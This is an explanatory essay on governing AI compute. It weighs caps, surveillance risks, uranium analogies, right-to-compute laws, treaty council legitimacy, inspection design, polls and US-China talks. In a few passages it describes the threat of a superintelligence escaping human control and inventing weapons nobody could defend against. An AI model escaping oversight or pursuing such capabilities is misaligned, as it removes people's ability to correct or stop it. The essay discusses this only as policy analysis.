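Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks are much cheaper to carry out than to stop. Their main example is biological weapons, and the Covid-19 pandemic gives it some support. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, but no country authorised a vaccine that had completed a large trial until Britain did in December. By then the virus had spread around the world. An engineered pathogen could be deadlier, and its makers could release it in several cities at once.

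Even where defenders can win eventually, as they might in computer security, attackers may get powerful AI before defenders have repaired every important system. A temporary cap could give defenders time to catch up. But it might also deny them better tools, because AI systems that threaten computers can also find and fix security flaws. Amodei expects AI to be among the best defences against AI that others misuse or build carelessly.

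Resilience is least convincing against a superintelligence that escapes human control. Backups and vaccines protect against particular kinds of damage, but a system more capable than its opponents could look for whatever they had left unprotected. Scher and colleagues expect such a system to invent at least one weapon that nobody could defend against. They can't prove this, but if they are right, a government that relied on resilience alone would have no protection from that weapon.

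## Could the power to control compute become a tyranny?

Governments that can't defend against a dangerous technology may have to prevent people from using it, which takes power. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) argues that humanity might one day need much more of this power than any free society has accepted. The paper is about technology in general and mentions AI only in passing, but its reasoning helps show how far compute controls might have to go.

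### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his view, humanity has avoided a black ball through luck, not careful policy.

Nuclear weapons are hard to make because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and glass. A government that learned of this could close every physics department, but it couldn't explain why without giving away the secret, and the expelled students would start guessing. It could ban glass and seize batteries, but people would hide some, and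 sooner or later somebody would destroy a city.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is the world as it is now:

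- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have widely varying motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

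Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He sees little hope in halting technology altogether, which would itself be a catastrophe, or in changing people's motives. Even halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%, because some weapons would need just one willing user. That leaves preventive policing, which stops people before they act, and global governance strong enough to bind states.

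| Source of danger | Bostrom's example | What would contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can cause mass destruction | Nuclear weapons made from household materials | Preventive policing everywhere, with global governance to make reluctant states take part |
| A few powerful states gain by using a destructive technology | Nuclear weapons that make it safe to strike first | Global governance |
| Many people each do slight harm that adds up | Much worse global warming | Global governance |
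| A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Caution, if everyone else is cautious too |

A race to superintelligence mostly belongs in the second row. Bostrom notes that the leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. While frontier training needs tens of thousands of chips, only a few companies and governments can take part, and a treaty with inspections of large data centres might restrain them without anyone having to watch ordinary people. But as better methods reduce the compute needed, the danger moves towards the first row. If someone could train a catastrophic model on a home computer, an agreement between governments would work only if each government also policed its own population.

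### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom illustrates extreme preventive policing with the "High-tech Panopticon", a scenario with deliberately Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. AI interprets the video and sound in real time and alerts a "freedom officer" to anything suspicious. The officer can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most indoor spaces. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and AI check the officers for abuse.

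Bostrom calculates that if the cost of a surveillance system fell to around $140 per person per year, it could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of global economic output. His figure is a threshold for affordability, not a forecast of when the cost will fall that far. At that price, monitoring today's 8.3 billion people would cost about $1.2 trillion a year, nearly three times what Nvidia's data-centre customers spend at the latest rate. He thinks savings on ordinary crime could more than cover the cost.

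People might accept harsher measures after an attack. In his Szilard example, Bostrom expects strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter once a few great cities have been destroyed. He also thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be undeterrable. That would be at least 8,300 people today, so the policy would also imprison at least 830,000 innocent people.

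Waiting for clear evidence of a black ball might not work, because such a system would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. Governments could instead build the system early and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is risky "even if one does not intend for the key to be turned". Governments could partly reduce the risk by requiring several independent parties to approve any use, and by showing each official only the information needed for a decision. He also suggests that building a system carefully in calm times might keep governments from building a worse one in a panic.

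Bostrom also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its beliefs, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. He adds that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He gives no overall verdict, but says the vulnerable world hypothesis provides one reason in favour of surveillance and global governance, which others must weigh against the dangers. Critics sometimes overlook this. A commenter objected that *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* treated the panopticon as Bostrom's plan, and the essay's writer admitted to having been "a little sloppy".

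The urn metaphor also makes inventions seem more surprising than they usually are, so Bostrom adjusts it by supposing that a ball's texture gives a clue to its colour. Where researchers can see a danger coming, governments can control a few materials or machines and leave most people alone. For example, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine. Monitoring large data centres is a similar approach.

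### From watching chips to watching people

Unlike a freedom tag, most compute monitoring covers machines in large data centers, nearly all owned by companies, and few people would notice it. It becomes surveillance of people when regulators can no longer learn what they need from the hardware alone.

Enforcing a compute cap could require monitoring home computers within a few years. MIRI's proposed treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, which exempts almost everyone. But Nvidia's gaming graphics card, the RTX 5090, is about a fifth as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic used in training. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, one such card could do the work of today's 16 H100s in about four years, though its smaller memory would make this harder. Companies sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, and inspectors would have to know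 what people were running on them at home to keep the same level of control.

Scher and colleagues want to avoid that, and their research ban is partly meant to keep home computers harmless. But the ban would bring surveillance of people from the start. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to rely on non-invasive methods such as interviews, but these are a poor way to catch someone who lies, so officials would be tempted to look at what researchers read, write and say to one another.

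A ban could also draw attention to the ideas it is meant to suppress, as in the Szilard example. Bostrom cites a dispute over avian flu research, in which scientists' attempts to withhold results may have made those results better known.

Cloud customers' rental records are roughly enough to enforce a limit on training, but if the danger comes from what people do with a finished model, regulators would need to examine users' requests, which may include medical problems, legal trouble or political plans. Privacy-preserving checks could hide most of this from officials, but someone would still decide what the software searched for, and could change it later.

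American phone surveillance shows how such powers can widen. The Patriot Act of 2001 let investigators demand business records relevant to a terrorism case. From 2006, the government used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans who had no link to terrorism. The public found out from a leak in 2013. Two years later, a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it. Correcting the abuse took nine years and depended on someone breaking secrecy rules.

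### Is compute like uranium?

Supporters of strict limits often note that governments already track uranium and inspect the plants that enrich it, and few people feel oppressed by this. One critic, who reports having advised the US government on chip export controls, thinks the comparison fails. Apart from depleted uranium, uranium has only two main large-scale uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the fuel and ignore everyone who uses the power. AI chips are general-purpose, so a government that wants to control what they do has to watch the people and businesses that use them.

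The critic spent months looking for a technical way to stop only the most dangerous uses of chips while protecting privacy and freedom in nearly all others, and concluded that there probably isn't one. Whoever enforced strict controls would therefore hold great power, because the controls would have to be severe and compute is so valuable. Many democracies are weakening, and a leader could use this power to rule permanently. Such rule might be worse than extinction if it involved vast suffering. The critic accepts some export controls and identity checks on customers, but thinks strict control of the world's compute is probably more dangerous than the risks it is meant to prevent.

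Uranium is easier to monitor than compute for two more physical reasons. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, most reactor fuel contains 3% to 5%, and weapons usually need around 90%. Inspectors can measure these differences, whereas a FLOP used on a forbidden model is no different from one used on a weather forecast. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also stays roughly the same from year to year, while the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling.

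The comparison with electricity works fairly well for large data centres that sell access to finished models. Their customers resemble people who use electricity, since they receive answers and never control the chips. Inspectors could check the company's training without reading those answers. The comparison fails when customers rent the chips and choose what to run, or when a home computer is powerful enough to require inspection.

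The failed search deserves some weight because the searcher knows the subject. But one person's failure doesn't prove that no mechanism is possible, and the goal was harder than what a simple cap requires. To enforce a limit on FLOP, inspectors only have to establish how much computation went into a model, not whether its purpose was dangerous. Researchers have designs that might show this without exposing the owner's secrets, though nobody has built a complete system.

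### Would an uncontrolled race be worse?

Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could misuse a system that centralises AI hardware, monitors training and tracks researchers, but argue that the present course carries a far greater risk of tyranny. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. A halt would prevent this and give societies time to create institutions that could handle such power.

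They propose three kinds of safeguard: control shared among several countries, narrowly defined powers, and openness about how officials use them. As a precedent for these powers, they point out that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of people inside the country. People who worry about government surveillance may find this precedent more alarming than reassuring.

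The safeguards would help, but each has a gap. Shared control would make it harder for the United States and China to use the system against each other, but it wouldn't stop either government from using it against its own citizens. Narrow powers might have to widen as training methods improved. Openness conflicts with a research ban, because an official who explains exactly why a method is forbidden may teach people how to use it.

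The treaty also has no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues would keep it until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest conditions for ending it, such as a record of researchers solving alignment problems over several years, but leave the details open. Officials who wanted to keep their powers could probably find experts who thought the conditions hadn't yet been met.

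Each side compares its own remedy, working roughly as intended, with a disastrous version of the other's. MIRI's researchers compare a well-run treaty with a race that ends in rule by a handful of people, while the critic compares a treaty captured by a would-be dictator with a world that copes imperfectly without a treaty. A fair comparison would also include badly run treaties, and races in which several companies or countries reach similar abilities at about the same time and limit one another's power.

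MIRI's reply also fits awkwardly with its forecast that a superintelligence built with current methods would escape human control, in which case nobody would rule through it. The warning about one to ten people is therefore aimed mainly at readers who think developers will learn to control such a system. The critic has a similar difficulty. If AI could make a dictatorship permanent, leaving it unregulated would also be dangerous, because a company or government could use it to create one without any treaty.

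A rough calculation shows what the two sides need to estimate. Suppose strict control makes extinction less likely but permanent tyranny more likely. The table shows how large an increase in the chance of tyranny would cancel out the benefit.

| Permanent tyranny compared with extinction | Control cuts extinction risk by 1 percentage point | By 5 points | By 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 2 points | 10 points | 40 points |
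| Equally bad | 1 point | 5 points | 20 points |
| Twice as bad | 0.5 points | 2.5 points | 10 points |

If Scher and colleagues are right, control reduces the risks of both tyranny and extinction, so there is no trade-off. The critic thinks control probably increases the risk of tyranny more than it reduces the risk of extinction. Neither has evidence that could settle how large these effects are, but the design of the controls matters. A cap that covers a few hundred large data centres is much less useful to a dictator than one that covers researchers' conversations and home computers.

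### What would make a tyranny last?

In a chapter on totalitarianism that he quotes in a post for Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He warns that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for a world government, and that countries called on to unite against threats should consider whether "unification itself is the greater threat". He calls the estimate guesswork and says that readers who fear for their own future because of the chapter are taking him too seriously.

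Caplan's explanation of why such regimes end is more useful than the number. In an earlier post for Econlib (2005), he calls succession the key to a totalitarian state's survival. Stalin's successor denounced him within three years of his death, and China began to open its economy two years after Mao died. A regime could shield future leaders from foreign ideas to keep them loyal, but it would then fall behind freer rivals. Caplan concludes that the greatest technological danger is anything that solves the succession problem, and the greatest political danger is movement towards world government.

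By this reasoning, a worldwide compute cap could delay the arrival of AI enforcers, which would never grow old or change sides and so would solve a dictatorship's succession problem better than any human heir. But it would also relieve some of the outside pressure on a closed dictatorship, which would have less reason to fear falling behind in AI if a treaty held everyone at the same level.

A regime that wanted to rule permanently would still face serious obstacles. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, such a regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government. It would then have to eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. Controlling compute would help with several of these tasks but wouldn't be enough to accomplish any of them.

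The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet" by moving to another country. A worldwide ban on AI research would likewise leave researchers with no country to move to that had different rules. A treaty on one technology is much less than a world government, however, and the IAEA has inspected nuclear sites around the world for more than sixty years without becoming a government. But a body that decided who could use AI chips might control much of what those chips produce, a power that IAEA inspectors don't have over the electricity from reactors.

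### Too much state, or too little

A government can also endanger freedom by being too weak. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe liberty as a "narrow corridor" between a state that dominates society and one that can't keep order. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies the idea to AI that matches skilled people at a wide range of mental tasks. Such AI could create a "despotic Leviathan" by greatly improving surveillance and control. It could instead create an "absent Leviathan" if it made companies and other private groups so capable that governments lost their authority.

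Strict compute controls push society towards the first danger, and an uncontrolled race could lead to either. Bullock and colleagues expect the balance to shift as governments automate officials' decisions, reorganise agencies around AI systems, and change how citizens influence policy.

Better information doesn't automatically give a state more power. Bullock and colleagues describe a government system that identified fraudulent firms. Inspections confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the tax department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process. Understaffing would limit a compute regime's abuses as well as its effectiveness. If AI removed that limit, courts, journalists and legislators would also need more capacity to check the agencies. Bullock and colleagues recommend technology that protects privacy, meaningful human oversight, and new ways for citizens to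 take part in decisions.

### Laws that declare a right to compute

Some American legislators want to restrain government before it acquires such powers. Montana's governor signed the Right to Compute Act on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The resulting statute, Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), requires state restrictions on owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest" if they infringe on fundamental rights to property and free expression. This resembles strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply to laws. The preamble to the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) presents the law as a response to "far-reaching restrictions" that federal and state governments increasingly propose.

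ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* favours such laws because the government would have to prove that its rule is necessary, and citizens would no longer have to persuade an agency that a technology is lawful. ALEC Action is linked to a group that writes model bills for state legislatures, including a Right to Compute Act. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* also argues that states with these laws will attract data centres and jobs. It reports that Ohio legislators introduced a similar bill in 2025.

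New Hampshire would have been the second state to pass a right-to-compute law, according to ALEC Action. Its bill also cited the state's constitutional right to privacy (New Hampshire Liberty Alliance, *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes*, 2026). A House committee backed the bill 15–0 and the House passed it in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *relative to the right to compute*), but it then went to interim study and did not become law (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*, 2026). A proposed amendment to the state constitution had already failed that January (LegiList, *CACR 6*).

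The trade group NetChoice supported the New Hampshire bill and praised it for defining computational resources broadly enough to include algorithms. A law that broad could protect research into training methods as well as the ownership of chips. Preventing a catastrophe would surely count as a compelling interest, so a court would probably focus on whether a restriction was necessary and narrow. A state that required reports on very large training runs would have a reasonable chance of passing this test. Limiting everyone to 16 H100s would be harder to defend, because the state's evidence would be mostly forecasts.

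State laws that protect the use of computers, such as Montana's, would do little to stop a national or worldwide cap. Federal law overrides state law, and Montana's Act protects only lawful uses, so it would not cover a training run that Congress had banned. Montana's legislature could also repeal the Act with an ordinary vote. The Act constrains Montana's own agencies and towns more firmly, but they are unlikely to try to control the world's compute.

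## Who would have the right to impose these limits?

The power to enforce a compute cap doesn't give anyone the right to impose one. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane describe a legitimate institution as one that has the right to rule and whose decisions people have reason to respect even when they disagree. Legitimacy also makes a cap easier to enforce. A government that thinks the rules are a rival's trick is more likely to hide chips, and an employee who thinks so is less likely to report a secret project.

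Six tests cover most of what people dispute about such powers:

- Lawful authority: the decision-maker acts under a valid law or treaty.
- Consent or representation: those who must obey have agreed to the rule, or can choose and remove the people who decide for them.
- Proportionality: the limits go no further than the danger requires.
- Openness: people can find out what the rules are and how officials use them.
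- Appeal: somebody independent can overturn a decision.
- A way to end the rule: a known procedure exists for changing or abolishing it.

| Test | AI companies acting alone | National government | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful authority | Only over their own models and contracts | A statute, or an order based on one | A treaty, for the countries that join |
| Consent or representation | Shareholders and customers at most | Its own citizens, if elections are free | Member governments |
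| Proportionality | No outside check | Courts and legislators can check | Depends on the treaty |
| Openness | Whatever the company publishes | Public laws, with exceptions for security | Whatever members let it publish |
| Appeal | Little beyond a lawsuit over a contract | Courts, with gaps | None unless members create one |
| A way to end the rule | The company can stop at any time | Repeal | Withdrawal, or a decision under the treaty |

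### Companies and governments acting alone

Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission to delay its own training in November 2026, and it can resume whenever it likes. Companies have much less right to limit one another. American courts usually treat an agreement among competitors to restrict output as illegal under the Sherman Act of 1890, even if the companies had good intentions. Courts are more likely to allow joint safety standards, but companies that wanted to agree on a compute cap would be wise to get an exemption from Congress first.

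A dominant supplier can also impose rules through its contracts. Nvidia said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its tracking software, though no legislature had voted on the requirement. A neocloud that objects can in principle buy other chips, but Nvidia's market share is so large that buying from it is a weak form of consent.

A cap passed by Congress would do better on most of the tests, because voters could replace the legislators, courts could hear challenges and a later Congress could repeal it. Export controls do less well, partly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department from most of the usual duties to consult the public on new rules and from most ordinary court review. The department's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips also applies worldwide, so it covers people such as the owner of a data centre in Malaysia,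 who can't vote in American elections and, if unable to get a licence, has little chance of winning in an American court.

Only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States. An American cap would affect the rest without their agreement, but so would an American decision to let companies race. This is the main argument for an international body.

### MIRI's two-member council

MIRI's draft treaty would be open to all countries, but an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern it. The council would set policy, adopt the budget, appoint a director-general and approve challenge inspections of suspected violations. It would also oversee a technical body that coordinates the restrictions and inspections. The council could make new decisions only by consensus, and either member could veto a decision by the technical body.

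Scher and colleagues argue for starting with only these two countries because no AI agreement can work without them and a small council can change the rules quickly. They expect to add other states that are powerful or have particular leverage over AI development.

Their point about speed is easy to illustrate. Suppose each member supports 80% of proposals, independently of the others.

| Council members | Proposals adopted by consensus | Adopted by a two-thirds majority |
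|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 64% |
| 5 | 33% | 74% |
| 15 | 4% | 94% |

A large council that needed consensus would rarely decide anything. Majority voting would solve that problem, but the United States and China could then lose votes on matters they consider vital to their security, and neither is likely to accept that. The UN Security Council is a compromise. It needs nine votes from its 15 members to act, but five of them have a veto.

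If China and the United States must agree to change the cap, either rival can keep it where it is. Better training methods weaken a fixed cap, so a member that wanted looser limits could get them by refusing to lower the number. If challenge inspections also need consensus, each country could block inspections on its own territory.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the opposite rule. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41 members of its executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. That protects the accuser from a veto, but no country requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

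### The other four-fifths of the world

About 21% of the world's people live in the United States or China. The other 79% would face the same danger from superintelligence and live under the same monitoring, but their governments would have no vote on the council. Most Chinese citizens would have little say either, because they can't vote their government out.

One critic of proposals for an "IAEA for AI" argues that whoever inspects also decides what counts as a violation, so inspection is never just a technical matter. The critic's team coded 128 arms-control agreements for the power to inspect, the burden of complying, and the ability to contest a finding. Inspection powers and burdens rose almost together, while the ability to contest findings lagged behind. This supports the critic's worry but doesn't prove it, because the coding records which clauses exist and can't show which countries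 bear the burden.

Countries would also be under pressure to consent to MIRI's treaty. Only members could own or operate AI chips that, if unsupervised, might lead to superintelligence. A country that refused to join would give up advanced computing as well as its influence over the rules.

Taiwan is an especially awkward case because inspectors would need access to TSMC's factories there, but Beijing would object to Taiwan signing a treaty as a state. The IAEA has worked around the same problem by continuing to inspect Taiwan's nuclear plants after expelling Taiwan in 1971. Inspectors get the access they need under that arrangement, but Taiwan has no vote.

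The best defence of the two-member council is that people in Brazil or Nigeria have no vote on the AI race now either, and MIRI thinks the race could kill them. Buchanan and Keohane likewise hold that people should judge an institution partly against the feasible alternatives. But they also require the continuing consent of democratic states, which is hard to claim if a country would lose its chips by leaving the treaty.

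The United States and China could keep their vetoes and still answer part of the objection by letting any member request an inspection, see the results and record its disagreement. They could also add a few elected seats, as the Security Council has, though each new member with a veto would make consensus harder.

### Who should carry out the inspections?

Countries can inspect each other, set up a new organisation to do it, or use an existing one. In April 2026, Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre brought together about 60 arms-control professionals, researchers and students online for two days to study what earlier treaties had done. They used a database of 99 verification arrangements from agreements made between 1959 and 2015.

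Two of the teams published results that look different but agree. Uppsala University reports one team's finding that, in multilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other in 53% of arrangements, a body created by the treaty did so in 26%, and an outside body in 21%. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, put the share for institutions at 47.4%, which combines the two kinds of body. The percentages correspond to these counts:

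| Who inspects | Two-party agreements | Multilateral agreements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) | 78 |
| An institution | 3 (5%) | 18 (47%) | 21 |
| Total | 61 | 38 | 99 |

One discrepancy remains, since one team counted 31 agreements and the other 33, but it doesn't change the percentages.

Two countries can inspect each other very thoroughly. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But the number of pairs of countries grows quickly as more join. If all 191 parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty inspected one another, they would have to organise inspections for 18,145 pairs. A neutral body avoids this, and governments would find its conclusions harder to dismiss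 as a rival's propaganda.

Treaties also tend to assign the hardest work to institutions, which are responsible for 9 of the 13 arrangements for challenge inspections but only 21 of the 99 arrangements overall. These figures describe what treaties allow, not how often those powers were used. The 99 arrangements come from only about thirty agreements, so a few long treaties could strongly influence the pattern.

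One team recommends that AI governance start with two-party arrangements in which governments oversee laboratories, while preparing an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation for a multilateral treaty. It would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of electricity, chip sales and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger some inspections automatically, because countries have been reluctant to accuse a state that a great power protects. MIRI's plan lies between these models, with a joint technical body alongside independent checks by the United States and China.

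Automatic triggers would prevent the two powers from shielding themselves and their allies, so the powers might reject them. Someone would also have to decide where to set the triggers, and that decision would determine how many innocent sites inspectors disturb.

Staffing could also undermine a neutral inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at frontier companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who hopes to work for one of those companies has a reason to be lenient with it. Banning inspectors from working for companies they inspected for a few years after leaving the inspectorate would help, but it would make recruitment even harder.

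### Does the nuclear system protect existing powers?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two classes. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 can keep their arsenals and only have to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All the others must give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections of all their nuclear material. More than fifty years after the treaty took effect, the five still have their weapons, and the United States and Russia hold nearly 90% of the world's warheads.

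India refused to join because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and it tested weapons in 1974 and 1998. In 2008, the main nuclear suppliers agreed to sell it civilian technology anyway. Other countries could reasonably conclude that defiance is rewarded, so an unequal treaty may be unstable as well as unfair.

Still, the system has probably prevented a lot of proliferation. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa dismantled its weapons before joining the treaty in 1991. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states, even though India, Pakistan and Israel developed nuclear weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving.

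MIRI's treaty is fairer in one important way, because its cap would also bind the United States and China. But companies could keep running models they had already trained, while nobody could train new ones of the same size, so countries whose companies had built the largest models would keep their lead for as long as the halt lasted. Scher and colleagues suggest offering other members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, much as the nuclear treaty promises peaceful technology to countries that give up the bomb. If the two powers could withdraw that access at any time, other members would be dependent on them.

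A country might also gain less by defying an AI treaty than India gained from its nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon can make its owner safer, but a superintelligence that escapes control also endangers the country that built it. That danger deters only governments that believe they would lose control. A government that expected to stay in control would expect to gain far more from superintelligence than from nuclear weapons.

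### What Americans have said they want

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

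*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view. The margin of error was 2.9 points for the whole sample, but it would be around 5 points for Republicans if they made up about a third of those surveyed, so the poll doesn't firmly establish that most Republicans agree.

Other polls from the same month point in a similar direction:

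| Poll | Finding |
|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 64% say AI is developing "too fast" |
| Quinnipiac | 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies, and 73% are concerned about a potential threat to human survival |
| CBS News | Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it |
| Poll reported by Common Dreams | 68% of voters back the Sanders–Casar bill |

Independent standards have the broadest support, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but people can want such standards without wanting any limit on compute. The preference for slowing but not stopping in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* is in tension with the support for a pause in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), though some people may think of a pause as a way of slowing down. Common Dreams published its report on 10 September, 13 days before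 the sponsors released the text of the bill. The voters could therefore support the general idea, but not the definitions that determine which systems the bill would ban or who could go to prison.

None of these results shows support for surveillance. A person who thinks AI is moving too fast might still oppose inspectors recording what data centres compute, and would probably object more strongly to checks on home computers. To find out, pollsters would need to describe those powers and name who would hold them. Many people apparently want someone to control AI but don't trust those who would do it. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

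### What Trump and Xi agreed

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about advanced AI, but not about capping it. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*).

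After President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) is ambiguous, because he spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". If the agreement covers only major actions, each government could decide for itself what counts as major. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

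The agreement goes further than one from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would also matter for AI enforcers, since it seems to rule out an AI system that could launch a major attack on a foreign data centre by itself.

Trump also told NBC that the leaders had favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed and wouldn't allow strong regulations meant to control and suppress superintelligence. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call to keep the technology under human control. Xi's position is more favourable to an agreement, but it isn't support for a cap. Two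 months earlier, China had dismissed calls for a slowdown.

Neither government announced a limit on compute, training or research, or a right to inspect the other's data centres. Three days before the meeting, the United States had announced tighter limits on China's access to chips. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Even if Trump changed his mind, he couldn't bind the United States to a formal treaty on his own, because 67 of the 100 senators would have to approve it. In 1999, only 48 voted for a treaty banning nuclear tests. A president can make a less formal agreement without the Senate, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015, but the next president can abandon it, as Trump did in 2018. A cap meant to last for decades would need support from both parties, which would also give it a much stronger claim to represent Americans.

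### Limiting the limiters

A treaty could list exactly what officials may collect, such as the number and location of AI chips and the compute used in large training runs. It could forbid them to pass this information to police or tax authorities for other purposes. It could also let the council lower the compute cap up to tenfold on its own but require new approval from national legislatures to go further. At the historical rate of improvement, that range would last about two years.

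Expiry dates force supporters to make their case again, but the dates only work if people know what they are renewing. Congress renewed the Patriot Act's power to collect business records several times before the 2013 leak about phone records. After the leak, the power's approaching expiry in 2015 helped force a change. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

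Frequent renewals also make a long halt less likely to survive. Suppose each renewal has a 90% chance of passing. A 20-year halt that came up for renewal every five years would need three renewals and have a 73% chance of lasting. With renewals every two years, it would need nine, and the chance would fall to 39%. Supporters of a halt could reasonably accept short terms for the most intrusive powers, such as questioning researchers, and longer terms for the cap itself.

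People can usually challenge an official's decision in court, but courts may have no jurisdiction over an international body. The UN's terrorism sanctions show how independent review can be added. In 2001, a Security Council committee put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on a list of people whose assets all countries had to freeze, and he had no independent body to appeal to. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2008 that the EU had violated his right to be heard when it carried out the freeze. The Security Council created an ombudsperson the next year. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless the whole committee disagrees or a member refers the case to the Security Council. Kadi came off the list in 2012. A treaty on compute could create such an office from the start, so a company wouldn't have to wait a decade to contest a wrongful accusation.

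Inspectors should also publish how often they are wrong. False alarms are fairly easy to count once investigations finish, and separate figures for each country would show whether inspectors treated some more harshly than others. Missed violations are harder to count because nobody knows about them, so a separate team could plant fake violations and see how many the inspectors found. If they found all 30 of 30 planted violations, the public could be 95% confident that they missed no more than about 10% of similar cases. Bringing that down to 1% would take about 300 tests, all successful. The inspection body could publish totals after a delay, without describing the tests, to avoid teaching anyone how to cheat.

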